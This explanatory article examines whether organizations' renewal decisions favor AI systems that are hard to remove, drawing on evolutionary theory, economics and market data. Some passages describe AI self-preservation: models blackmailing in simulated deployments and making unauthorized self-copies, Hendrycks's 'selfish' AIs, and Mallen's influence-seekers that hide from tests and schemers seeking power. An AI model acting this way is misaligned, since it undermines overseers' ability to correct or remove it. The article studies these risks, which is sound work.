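# Deployment-time selection favoring AI systems that are hard to remove

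## How organizations select among AI systems after deployment

Deployment-time selection is the process by which organizations keep, copy, expand or drop the AI systems they already use. It happens through ordinary business decisions, such as renewing a contract, reusing in one office a setup that worked in another, sending an agent more cases, or switching one off. Over many such decisions, some traits become more common among the systems in use. Researchers in AI safety and economics have described this as a form of evolution and asked which traits it favors. One answer is that it favors systems that are hard to remove. On this account, organizations grow dependent on AI because they have dropped the systems that were easy to remove, and this can happen without any person or AI system intending it.

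### What organizations keep, copy and drop

A language model alone takes in text and returns text. To settle an insurance claim, it also needs instructions, access to the policy database, a place to keep notes between cases, and authority to pay or refuse. An AI system is a model together with this setup, which engineers usually call a harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns tool calls, memory, logging, and messages to and from users and other services to the harness, leaving only the reasoning to the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists eight components and separates some that people often merge, such as sandboxing, which limits what an agent can do at all, and permissions, which determine which of those things it may do without asking.

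The EU's AI Act also distinguishes models from systems. Under recital 97, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission treats AI agents as AI systems because they typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface.

Organizations choose an AI system's model separately from its harness, the software around the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) notes that a team can put a newer model inside an existing agent or move a working agent to a new application. The study tested different pairings of model and harness on three sets of computer tasks and found that the same model could cost several times more under one harness than under another. Replacing the model is a smaller step than replacing the whole system, because much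 of what ties a system to an office (stored notes, file formats, connections to other software) is in the harness and can stay in place when the model changes.

Organizations often keep a system without deciding to, because it runs until someone stops it. They expand it by giving it more cases, permissions or running instances, and copy it by installing the same setup elsewhere or modeling a new system on it. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) contrasts this with how firms treat staff. A firm can promote a good claims manager to one post, but it can install a successful AI system in many departments at once and reuse its parts in others. Selection also works on individual running instances. For example, a customer may give further work to whichever instance finished the previous job, or a platform may shut out an instance for breaking its rules (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, *Alignment by Socialization*,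 2026).

An AI system's removal cost is what an organization must spend, lose or risk to take the system out and do its work another way. This can include staff time to rebuild connections, the loss of years of stored notes, and the risk that claims go unpaid for a month. A system is hard to remove if its removal cost is high relative to that of other systems doing similar work, whatever its quality.

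### Selection in training and selection in deployment

A kind of selection also happens before deployment. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step so that its outputs score better against an objective. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare this to the development of a single organism. They compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, which determine which models people use, copy or ban, to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and replicates. The analogy is imperfect because training can also involve selection among copies. A developer can run many instances of a model, carry forward those whose actions earned a reward and discard the rest.

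A firmer difference between training and deployment-time selection is whether the criterion is written down. Developers write down a training score, so they can inspect it even when they choose it badly. Deployment-time selection has no written criterion and depends on whatever affects a renewal decision, including the difficulty of removing the system, which arises only after a particular office has used it for some time.

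### Lewontin's three conditions

Whether deployed AI systems literally evolve depends on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in *The Units of Selection* (1970) as the logical core of Darwin's theory. Individuals in a population must differ in form, physiology or behavior, different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. The population evolves as long as all three hold.

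Lewontin stressed that natural selection requires few conditions. Traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes, and resources don't have to be scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more nutrient than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population still rises. Similarly, a company could keep adding AI systems without limit, and a type it seldom dropped would still become more common relative to the others.

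Later biologists loosened the wording about inheritance. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that only the trait has to be inherited, not the advantage it brings. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer helps anyone in it. The resemblance can also be weak, since offspring need only be more like their parents than like individuals picked at random.

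Deployed AI systems vary. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organize scattered records, paired nine models with five harnesses, giving 45 systems to compare. Offices add further variation through their own prompts, memories and permissions.

AI systems also inherit traits from earlier systems. When a team copies a setup or puts a new model into an old one, it extends a lineage, a line of systems in which each is a copy or successor of the last. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the label "Lamarckian" for cases in which later models or agents inherit improvements that earlier ones learned, after the old theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Only some of the features that make a system hard to remove are inherited. A copied setup keeps its custom file formats, but a copy installed at another firm starts without the original's connections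 to the first firm's accounting department. In place of those connections, the copy inherits at most a tendency to collect its own, and only observation can show how strong that tendency is.

Rates of survival and copying differ too, since organizations drop some systems within months and roll others out across the company. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe lines of models that replicate through deployment, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention, and they note that none of this requires an intention to reproduce. Lewontin's conditions can be met whatever causes the rates to differ. Quality, price, fashion and difficulty of removal can all contribute, and the serious disagreement is over how much difficulty of removal matters relative to the others.

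### Persistence and copying

A trait can become more common among AI systems because organizations less often drop systems that have it (selection by persistence) or because they model new systems on those that survived (selection by copying). The economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) draw this distinction for firms and other social bodies in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, calling the two processes subset selection and generative selection. In their example of subset selection, a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer in a herd, which raises the average speed although no reindeer runs any faster and no calf has been born. Bankruptcy changes a population of firms in the same way. Subset selection eventually stops because it uses up the existing variety, whereas copying can continue indefinitely because imperfect copies keep supplying new variants.

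Suppose a company runs twenty AI agents, ten easy to remove and ten hard to remove, and a review drops four of the easy ones and two of the hard ones. The hard-to-remove share rises from 50 to 57 percent, although the number of such agents falls from ten to eight. The final mix depends on how the company replaces the six it dropped. If it buys six agents that are easy to remove, the hard-to-remove share falls to 40 percent. If it models the new agents on the survivors in proportion to their numbers, three or four of the six will be hard to remove, bringing the total to eleven or twelve, more than before the review.

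Biologists can argue over whether survival without reproduction counts as natural selection, but the answer makes little difference to a company left with the eight agents it could not easily drop. Godfrey-Smith leans toward treating such survival as a fragment of natural selection, and adds that when generations overlap, there is no sharp line between the fragment and the full process.

Hodgson and Knudsen caution that selection does not imply improvement and does not exclude human choice. A wolverine that caught the fastest reindeer, for example, would also be selecting. Managers' deliberate decisions bankrupt firms, but the resulting pattern of survivors need not reflect any one person's decision. In domestication, as with crops and dogs, people choose which variants reproduce, while in blind selection no one chooses the outcome. A series of budget reviews can resemble either, because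 people make every decision but may not choose the resulting mix of AI systems.

### Two claims agents at a budget review

An imaginary insurer runs two AI agents that handle motor claims. They settle the same number of claims, make errors at the same rate and cost the same to run. One, the portable agent, uses standard file formats and has a documented interface for other software. The other, the entangled agent, started out much the same, but over two years staff asked it for a custom summary for the fraud team, a feed of expected payouts for accounting, and letters in a layout that the legal department has since built its own templates around. Each request was reasonable, but no one kept a list of them.

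After a budget review, the insurer can keep only one agent. Removing the portable agent would cost $30,000, mostly for staff time to reroute its claims. Removing the entangled agent would cost $300,000, because three departments would need new connections and the accounts might be wrong for a quarter. The finance director keeps the entangled agent and expands its work to include the portable agent's claims.

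The following year, a vendor offers a new agent of equal quality that would save $60,000 a year. That comes to $180,000 over the insurer's three-year planning horizon, which is too little to justify replacing the entangled agent, though it would have been ample reason to replace the portable one. Later, the insurer starts selling travel cover, and the team building a claims agent for it starts from the existing setup, including its custom formats. The entangled agent has been kept and then copied, even though it was never better than its rivals and none of the finance director's decisions was foolish.

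### Being kept and seeking to be kept

Organizations may keep a system because it is good. If an agent entangled with an organization's other systems makes fewer errors than a portable one, its survival is unremarkable. Real cases are harder to sort, because a feed to the accounting department is both useful and costly to rebuild. A fair test is whether the organization would switch to a rival that offered everything the present system does, including its connections, if switching were free. If it would, removal cost is holding the present system in place; otherwise, the organization is keeping the system for its quality.

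A system might also act to avoid being removed. Brennan and colleagues cite experiments in which models in simulated deployments used blackmail when someone threatened their goals or their continued operation. The entangled agent, by contrast, only produced the summaries and letters that staff asked for, and an auditor reading its logs would find no attempt to influence the review.

The argument that deployment-time selection spreads dependence on AI requires only that organizations keep some systems because they are hard to remove. The systems need not try to stay in place, so evidence on whether today's models resist shutdown would neither refute nor establish the argument. A system that did try to stay in place might well make itself harder to remove, which would strengthen the effect.

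The combined effect of many organizations' reviews over time is disputed. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that hard-to-remove systems accumulate and spread because organizations drop the others more often. A second view is that competition and providers' steady withdrawal of old models together remove any one system before the difficulty of removing it can matter much. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) describes this kind of competition, in which rivals displace models that predict poorly in real use. A third view is that people are domesticating AI by keeping and copying the systems they can control, so being hard to remove counts against a system.

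## The case that hard-to-remove systems spread

Hendrycks compares two hypothetical AIs, one that is simple to deactivate and one so tightly integrated into daily operations that deactivating it would be inconvenient or difficult. He argues that people are much more likely to deactivate the first, while the second stays in use. Anything that makes operators reluctant or unable to shut a system down therefore makes that system more likely to last.

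An AI might become hard to remove by arguing that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable. Operators might also come to depend on it for their success or basic needs, so that switching it off would have drastic consequences. This kind of dependence keeps the insurer's entangled agent in place, and it developed without the agent arguing for anything.

Hendrycks calls such behavior selfish, meaning that it helps the system propagate, often at others' expense, whatever the system intends. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get inside the animal, and natural selection produced this behavior without the fluke planning it.

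### What Hendrycks argues and what he assumes

The comparison is part of a longer argument that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, and Hendrycks supports some parts of it better than others. He expects AI systems to vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things and adapt general models to their needs. He expects later systems to resemble earlier ones because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. Both claims hold up against current practice.

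The claim about deactivation has less support. Apart from the thought experiment, Hendrycks only remarks that an AI that does not preserve itself is by definition less likely to propagate than one that does. That is true if the two kinds of AI are otherwise alike and people try to deactivate both equally often, but neither condition is guaranteed in an office. If the insurer only tried to remove agents that made too many errors, an accurate agent would be equally safe from removal whether it was portable or entangled. The argument assumes that organizations often consider dropping systems that work adequately, and that the difficulty of removal affects their decision.

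The argument also depends on this kind of selection being strong compared with deliberate choice. Hendrycks says only that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development, and he accepts that global coordination could prevent it. His evidence is historical. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is stronger and far more opaque. This history is some evidence that competition weakens caution, since developers gave up control for performance, but it includes no case of anyone keeping a worse system because switching to a better one would be difficult.

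Hendrycks's point about speed does not apply well to ordinary offices. He notes that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and he imagines self-rewriting AIs going through many generations in minutes. At the insurer, a generation lasts as long as a contract or a budget cycle, so any effect would take years to appear.

### Why organizations postpone a costly removal

The insurer must pay the removal cost upfront, while the savings from a better agent come in each year. A rival that saved $60,000 a year would repay the cost of removing the portable agent in six months. It would need five years to repay the $300,000 cost of removing the entangled agent, longer than the finance director's three-year horizon.

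Postponing a switch can make it harder to justify later. The entangled agent was cheapest to remove in its first month, when no one had a reason to remove it. Suppose staff requests add $40,000 a year to its removal cost. With a three-year horizon, a rival has to save the insurer $100,000 a year to justify a switch now, but about $113,000 a year to justify one twelve months later.

Repairs can also make a system harder to remove. *How to Optimize for Change*, by the programmer swyx, describes an imaginary company that runs on three lines of code. The middle line needs maintenance, but deleting it breaks the line after it, so the easiest response is to leave it in place and write a workaround. The insurer could easily do the same if the entangled agent misreads a new type of police report. The claims team might write a script that corrects the agent's output. The script would work only with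 that agent's output format, so the fix would make the agent harder to remove.

### Why the survivor becomes the template

The insurer's travel team copied the entangled agent because the security office had approved it, staff knew its quirks, and it was still available. The insurer had already dropped the portable agent. Each removal therefore leaves fewer systems for later teams to copy, even if those teams never consider how hard a system is to remove.

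Hendrycks expects companies with less capable designs to copy more capable ones, and the AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* suggests that people copy the models that seem more useful. A system can seem useful because it has been in service for a long time. An outsider who sees that the entangled agent has lasted four years, while two others came and went, may reasonably take its age as a sign of quality, although the difficulty of removing it explains its age just as well. This does not settle how much of the entanglement a copy would inherit.

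### Why extending a system is cheaper than adding one

Suppose the insurer also wants to automate household claims. A new agent would need access to the policy database, a feed to accounting and letters for the legal department to approve, at a cost of $90,000. The entangled agent already has all of these, and adding household claims would cost $15,000. A new agent would have to be worth $75,000 more to the insurer to justify its extra cost. Once the household team depends on the entangled agent too, removing it would disrupt four departments instead of three.

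In this case, the change is in the share of the work that hard-to-remove systems do. That share measures an organization's dependence better than a count of systems, which would not show the change because no new system appears.

Hendrycks extends this process in a scenario he labels as speculative. A company checks an AI's work closely at first, then drops the checks to be more efficient after months without needing to correct anything. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and lets the AI spend the company's money, direct other AIs and decide whom to employ. Each step saves money but leaves fewer people who know how to do the work, and training replacements is part of the cost of removing the AI.

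### The parallel in software

*Three Laws of Software Complexity*, an essay by the engineer Mahesh Balakrishnan, describes a similar drift in ordinary software. It defines a well-designed system as one that is easy to change and a badly designed system as one that is hard to change. People keep changing a well-designed system because they can. Most changes may do no harm, but eventually one makes the system hard to change, and it then tends to stay that way.

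Balakrishnan gives the example of a database with a clean interface to its storage engine, the component that writes data to disk, so that engineers can easily swap one engine for another. Someone then adds a function that makes sense for only one family of engines, and swapping is no longer easy. *Complexity Has Three Sources*, a commentary on Balakrishnan's laws, compares this process to thermodynamics, with good design as the unstable state and bad design as the stable one.

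A small risk per change is enough to produce this result. If each change has a 5 percent chance of making a system hard to change, and no one repairs the systems that become hard to change, 36 percent will still be easy to change after twenty changes and 8 percent after fifty. Repair slows this but may not prevent it. If 5 percent of the easy systems become hard to change each year and engineers restore 1 percent of the hard ones, five-sixths of systems will eventually be hard to change. If engineers restore 5 percent, the share settles at half.

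The evidence suggests that repair matters a good deal. The software researcher Lehman proposed a related law in the 1970s, which holds that changing software makes it more complex, and so makes further changes more expensive, unless people work to counter this (Entropic Thoughts). *Ancient lore* (2023) reports a comparison of studies that tested Lehman's laws on real projects. All of them confirmed that software keeps changing and growing, but most did not confirm the law of increasing complexity. Much of this work concerns open-source projects such as the Linux kernel, and software inside companies may differ. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the drift as automatic. An AI system whose owners regularly untangle its connections may stay removable for a long time.

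A second version of the idea depends less on decay. swyx quotes the engineer Malte Ubl: "Easy-to-replace systems tend to get replaced with hard-to-replace systems." Suppose the insurer plans to buy a new agent every year, ignores removal cost, and one in four agents on the market is hard to remove. Even if no agent deteriorates, the insurer will replace each portable one after a year and keep the first hard-to-remove one it buys. The chance that it has bought one within five years is about three in four.

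### Removal attempts that favor what resists removal

So far the insurer has mostly avoided removing its entangled agent. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels consider what happens when people try to remove AI systems and only partly succeed. Their April 2026 paper in *PNAS* is about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open environments.

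They claim that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that escape the control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to the way bacteria and pests evolve resistance to antibiotics and pesticides. Suppose an infection contains a million bacteria, ten of which resist a drug that kills 999 in every 1,000 of the others. After one course of treatment, about a thousand ordinary bacteria and the ten resistant ones remain, which raises the resistant share from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the patient takes the drug again, about nine in ten of the bacteria left will be resistant.

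The effect requires some bacteria to survive, so the paper makes an exception for control that is 100 percent effective. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the passage and accepts that its reasoning applies to AI systems that reproduce on their own in the wild. However, he and his colleague Simon Friederich think people are currently breeding AI to be obedient.

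An organization's cost-cutting drive could have a similar effect. Suppose a company runs 40 agents, eight of them hard to remove, and gives a team six months to retire as many as it can. The team retires 28 of the easy agents and one of the hard ones. Hard-to-remove agents made up 20 percent before the drive and 64 percent (seven of eleven) after it. A more thorough drive would raise the share further, unless the team also retired the remaining hard-to-remove agents.

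The company now has seven hard-to-remove agents instead of eight. The comparison with bacteria weakens here because bacteria multiply again without help, whereas office agents increase in number only when staff install more. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that some AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and that some have made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They add that these abilities did not evolve but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. The antibiotic analogy is close for systems that can copy themselves, but for the insurer's claims agents it describes only which ones remain after a removal drive, not how their numbers could grow again.

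Müller and colleagues also think that deliberate breeding can go wrong, because usefulness and controllability conflict. The institute's statement explains that farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect human control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may affect it. Similarly, access to more databases, a longer memory and wider permissions make a claims agent better at its job but also harder to remove. A buyer who chooses only for usefulness may therefore end up with a system that is hard to remove.

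### Mallen's behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, applies the idea of selection inside a model in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). Mallen treats an AI as a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A cognitive pattern is a computation within those weights that affects what the AI does, such as one that makes a robot reach for trash when trash is in view. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would act without it. A pattern gains influence when a selection process, such as training, strengthens it because of the behavior it causes.

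Mallen draws the process as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the coding agent example, the agent's actions affect how many tests its code passes and what score a second model gives its work, which add up to its reward. Training then strengthens the patterns that led to high-reward actions, and these patterns shape what the AI does when people put it to useful work. The graph labels this outcome "I have influence through deployment." To predict which patterns will survive, one asks how strongly the actions each pattern produces lead to that outcome.

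Selection favors patterns that secure deployment whether or not they aim at it, so patterns with very different aims can do equally well. A fitness-seeker aims at being deployed or at something that closely leads to it, such as reward. A schemer aims at something that deployment would help it get, such as long-term power. What Mallen calls a kludge is a patchwork of narrow motivations, such as passing the tests or pleasing the scoring model. None of these motivations concerns deployment, yet together they may earn as much reward as a fitness-seeker or a schemer would.

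Mallen treats selection as only part of the explanation. Training is never perfectly thorough, and an AI may keep habits from earlier training because it never tried the behavior that would have earned more reward. Mallen's model also leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its own aims, which could change those aims after training.

The same reasoning can extend to the insurer, although the causal links differ. Suppose an agent readily agrees to requests for custom formats. The legal department builds templates around its letters, which makes the agent harder to remove, and the insurer renews the contract. The habit of agreeing helped keep the agent in use, though no one chose it for that purpose. Renewal makes the habit more common among agents in use only because agents without it lose their contracts. It does not strengthen the habit within the agent, as a training reward would.

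Selection could also act through a model's memory, a route closer to Mallen's own. If every running instance of an AI can read and write a shared store of notes, those notes affect how the instances behave, and some kinds of notes may last and spread better than others. Mallen calls this cultural selection and considers current discussion of it quite speculative.

A system could also aim to stay in use. Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026) defines an influence-seeker as a cognitive pattern that seeks influence over the AI's behavior for its own sake and will give up reward to keep it. Developers could tell an influence-seeker from a pattern that seeks only reward by running what Mallen calls an honest test. They truthfully offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive, such as setting its own score to the maximum in an isolated environment.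 A reward-seeker that believes the offer accepts it, even though developers will then try to train the tendency away, whereas an influence-seeker refuses so that developers won't notice it.

Mallen therefore reaches a conclusion much like that of Müller and colleagues. If developers find a reward-seeker and train against the behavior that exposed it, they may end up with a pattern that is better at avoiding detection. Competition makes this more likely, because a developer with a visibly misaligned model has to choose between deploying it anyway, training against the warning signs, and falling behind. Mallen suggests keeping some high-quality tests out of training and studying why an intervention improved the results, since an AI can learn to pass a test without changing its aims.

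An influence-seeker in an office might be hard to tell from a good agent, because until it could seize control, its best way to stay in use would be to work well and cause no trouble. Mallen considers influence-seekers about as plausible as reward-seekers, but thinks it far from certain that either will arise, and describes the pure types as idealizations. The argument that hard-to-remove systems spread does not depend on influence-seekers. The kludge is closer to the insurer's case, because its habits keep it in use without being aimed at doing so.

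### Surviving and multiplying

A system can last a long time without spreading. An office can keep an old payroll program for thirty years without anyone installing another like it. Hendrycks blurs the difference between lasting and being copied. He defines fitness as the degree to which an AI propagates, which covers both, and he says that the survivor of his two AIs will "be propagated into the future."

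His answer is that evolution does not require reproduction, only that later versions of a population resemble earlier ones. He cites the Price equation, a formula for how the average of any trait changes from one period to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of systems that a given system leaves in the next period (counting itself if it survives), and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and what it leaves behind. The first term is a covariance (Cov), which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more systems behind. The second term averages the changes in the trait over all systems (E).

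The company with twenty agents dropped four of its ten easy agents and two of its ten hard ones. If z is 1 for a hard-to-remove agent and 0 for an easy one, the covariance is 0.05 and the average of w is 0.7. The first term is therefore about 0.07, which matches the rise in the share of hard-to-remove agents from 50 to 57 percent, even though no agent reproduced. The second term is zero because no agent changed, but it would be positive if portable agents were gradually becoming entangled, as the insurer's agent did over two years. Balakrishnan's account of decaying software also belongs in the second term, since a system can become harder to change without competing with any other.

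The equation shows that survival alone can shift the mix, but not how far. Suppose a company buys five easy-to-remove agents and five hard-to-remove ones a year, and each year drops 30 percent of its easy agents and 10 percent of its hard ones. The numbers level off at about 17 easy agents and 50 hard ones, where the company drops as many of each kind as it buys. Three-quarters of its agents are then hard to remove, even though it has never copied one. If it instead buys nine easy agents and one hard one a year, it ends up with 30 easy and 10 hard, so only a quarter are hard to remove. Survival alone thus makes hard-to-remove systems more common than they are among purchases, but the mix of purchases limits how common they can become.

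To go beyond that limit, hard-to-remove systems would also have to win more of the new purchases or copies. Balakrishnan gives a reason to expect this in some markets. Software makers competing for market share give application developers every feature they ask for, which attracts more users but also makes it harder for a rival to offer a substitute. One of his examples is Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs. It provides some guarantees that other designs can hardly reproduce.

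Some features that make a system hard to remove help it last but hinder its spread. For example, an agent whose value lies in its links to one accounting department is hard to remove from that office and hard to move to another. The systems best placed to spread would be easy to install and hard to remove.

One of Hendrycks's own examples shows that being hard to remove does not guarantee that a system will spread. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer an advantage by preventing users from removing it and by requiring it for certain websites. As web technology advanced, the browser became slow and incompatible with many sites, people stopped using it, and Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. Rivals imitated Google Chrome instead, and Microsoft built Internet Explorer's replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

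## The case that competition replaces any one system

Economists have a general explanation for losses like Internet Explorer's. An owner whose system costs more than a rival system is at a disadvantage. If the owner keeps it anyway, competitors take the owner's customers, and the system disappears along with the business.

### Firms that keep inferior methods

The economist Armen Alchian gave an early version of this account in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian argued that managers can't pick the most profitable course because they can't foresee where each one leads. Good methods spread anyway, because unprofitable firms close and profitable ones survive, whether their profits came from foresight or luck. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gas stations. Before long, the only people still driving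 are those who happened to pick that road.

On this view, it doesn't matter that the insurer's finance director had sound reasons to keep the entangled agent. An insurer that pays $60,000 a year more than its rivals to settle the same claims has to charge more or earn less. If the extra cost is large enough relative to its profits, the insurer loses business until it removes the agent or closes.

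Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms run on routines, settled ways of doing things that persist much as genes do. Firms with profitable routines expand, so those routines account for more of the industry's output. Firms with disappointing profits look for better routines, often by copying a competitor. An inferior method can therefore decline even if no firm goes bankrupt.

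New firms add to the pressure. An insurer founded this year has no templates or accounting feeds to rebuild, so it can buy the best agent available without having to remove an old one. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in the annual market report of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimated that start-ups earned 63 percent of business spending on AI applications, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Their main example is the start-up Cursor, which took much of the market held by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant backed by Microsoft. Cursor added features sooner and let programmers use each new model as soon as it came out. Menlo invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in reporting that they win.

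### Better and cheaper models within months

AI customers have reason to switch more often than customers in most industries. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models and their makers in records from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, two platforms that sell access to language models. In a 2026 version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of a given level of ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open models, whose weights anyone can download, cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones.

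Prices were still falling in late 2026. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that the average price businesses paid per million tokens (the pieces of text providers charge for) fell 21 percent in a month, though some of that drop may come from businesses moving to cheaper models.

Falling prices can make it worthwhile to replace a system even as the cost of removing it rises. Suppose a rival agent would save an insurer $60,000 a year now, and that saving grows by $30,000 each year. To justify replacing the entangled agent, the saving must be $100,000 a year now, and this threshold rises by about $13,000 each year as staff add requests. The saving reaches the threshold during the third year, and the insurer switches. If the saving grew by less than $13,000 a year, it would never reach the threshold.

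Developers adopt better models quickly. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) followed daily use from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, where app makers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. The study focuses on the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of each model jumped on release and settled within a few weeks.

As use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clearly fell, while use of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change. The two Gemini models, by contrast, gained users without a visible loss for any other model, and Fradkin infers that they enlarged the market. So none of the three releases visibly took users from another company. But OpenRouter's traffic grew about fivefold over the same months, which could hide some movement between companies, and the version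 of Gemini 2.5 Pro that most developers first used was free but capped.

Menlo Ventures (2025) found the same pattern when it surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at businesses about the previous year. Two-thirds had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23 percent had not changed models, and 11 percent had switched providers. A month after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, 45 percent of its customers were using it. Here competition replaces individual models quickly, but the provider's line of models continues.

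Older models can also stay in use until their provider retires them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined requests to open models through a Chinese service in the last quarter of 2025. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models still received the most requests, although DeepSeek had since released V3.1 and V3.2. A company may find it safer to keep a model that has passed its tests and that its prompts are tuned to than to switch to a nominally stronger one. Li and colleagues add that establishing inertia would require following the same customers over time, which a snapshot doesn't do.

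Cheaper models do not win customers automatically. *State of AI* (2026) compared prices across models on OpenRouter and found that a price 10 percent lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This probably understates the response to a price cut, since expensive models are often better. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate is that a 10 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 percent in the short run.

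Fradkin notes that developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude was more expensive ($3 per million tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4 percent against 72.9 percent). Claude may have had strengths that the benchmark didn't measure. Customers may also have stayed because of the brand, or because their coding tools worked best with Claude. Only the fit with existing tools seems to make a model harder to remove, and Fradkin's data can't separate it from the other explanations.

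Large price gaps seem to make customers switch eventually. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data showing that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US companies handled only 23 percent, although their total use was still rising. The paper concludes that switching costs slow such moves without preventing them. These moves are more likely on OpenRouter than elsewhere because its business is to make switching easy.

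### Using several models at once

Using competing products side by side, which economists call multi-homing, makes any one product easier to leave because a replacement is already running. Fradkin found multi-homing in all four apps studied in detail, two for coding and two for chatting with fictional characters. Among large companies, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, found that 81 percent were testing or using at least three families of models, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. Among individuals, 82 percent of the 170 active users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a technically minded group, used two or more chat assistants.

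Payment data also support this. Kharazian's figures come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks what its business customers buy. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of those businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 percent paid for at least one AI product. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of the businesses, or at least half of those that bought AI, must have paid both companies.

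A company that pays two providers may still not be ready to leave either. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models had grown but that most firms still concentrated their use on one, which they read as a sign of experimentation. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) concludes that companies usually add AI providers and seldom replace one with another. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points out that even in a market with many providers, a company can depend on one for a particular job because its tools and data are tied to that provider. According to the same paper, software that routes requests among models should reduce this dependence over time.

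Internet Explorer lost its users through multi-homing. Microsoft could stop people from deleting the browser, but not from installing another one beside it. Chrome attracted people with tabs, extensions and pop-up blocking, as Hendrycks recounts. Anyone who preferred Chrome could use it at once and leave Internet Explorer installed, so being hard to remove kept Internet Explorer on the computer but did not keep it in use.

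The change still took a long time. Internet Explorer had more than 90% of users in the early 2000s, and Chrome did not overtake it until about 2012. Many organizations had built internal websites that worked only in Internet Explorer. Microsoft added a compatibility mode to Edge for them and promised to support it until at least 2029, seven years after it withdrew Internet Explorer.

An insurer could split its claims between two agents, but it would have to build every connection to accounting, fraud and legal twice. Running two models inside one agent costs much less, because both can use the same connections.

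### The leading provider's share of business use

If competition can displace any one system, even the market leader should be able to lose its position. Several companies publish estimates of the leaders' market shares, and each has a commercial interest in that market.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, has the longest series, which tracks what businesses spend on direct access to models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, received half of this spending in 2023. Its share fell to 34 percent in 2024 (Menlo's report, quoted in Willison, 2024) and to 27 percent in 2025. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November, puts it at 31 percent, behind Anthropic's 55 percent. Google's share rose from 7 percent in 2023 to 21 percent in 2025, then fell to 9 percent in 2026.

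Wang and colleagues work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. They surveyed executives at 100 of the world's largest companies and ranked OpenAI first. SaaStr (2026), a media business for software companies, reports another estimate from a survey by Enterprise Technology Research, which sells such data to investors. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, provides a third from its own records.

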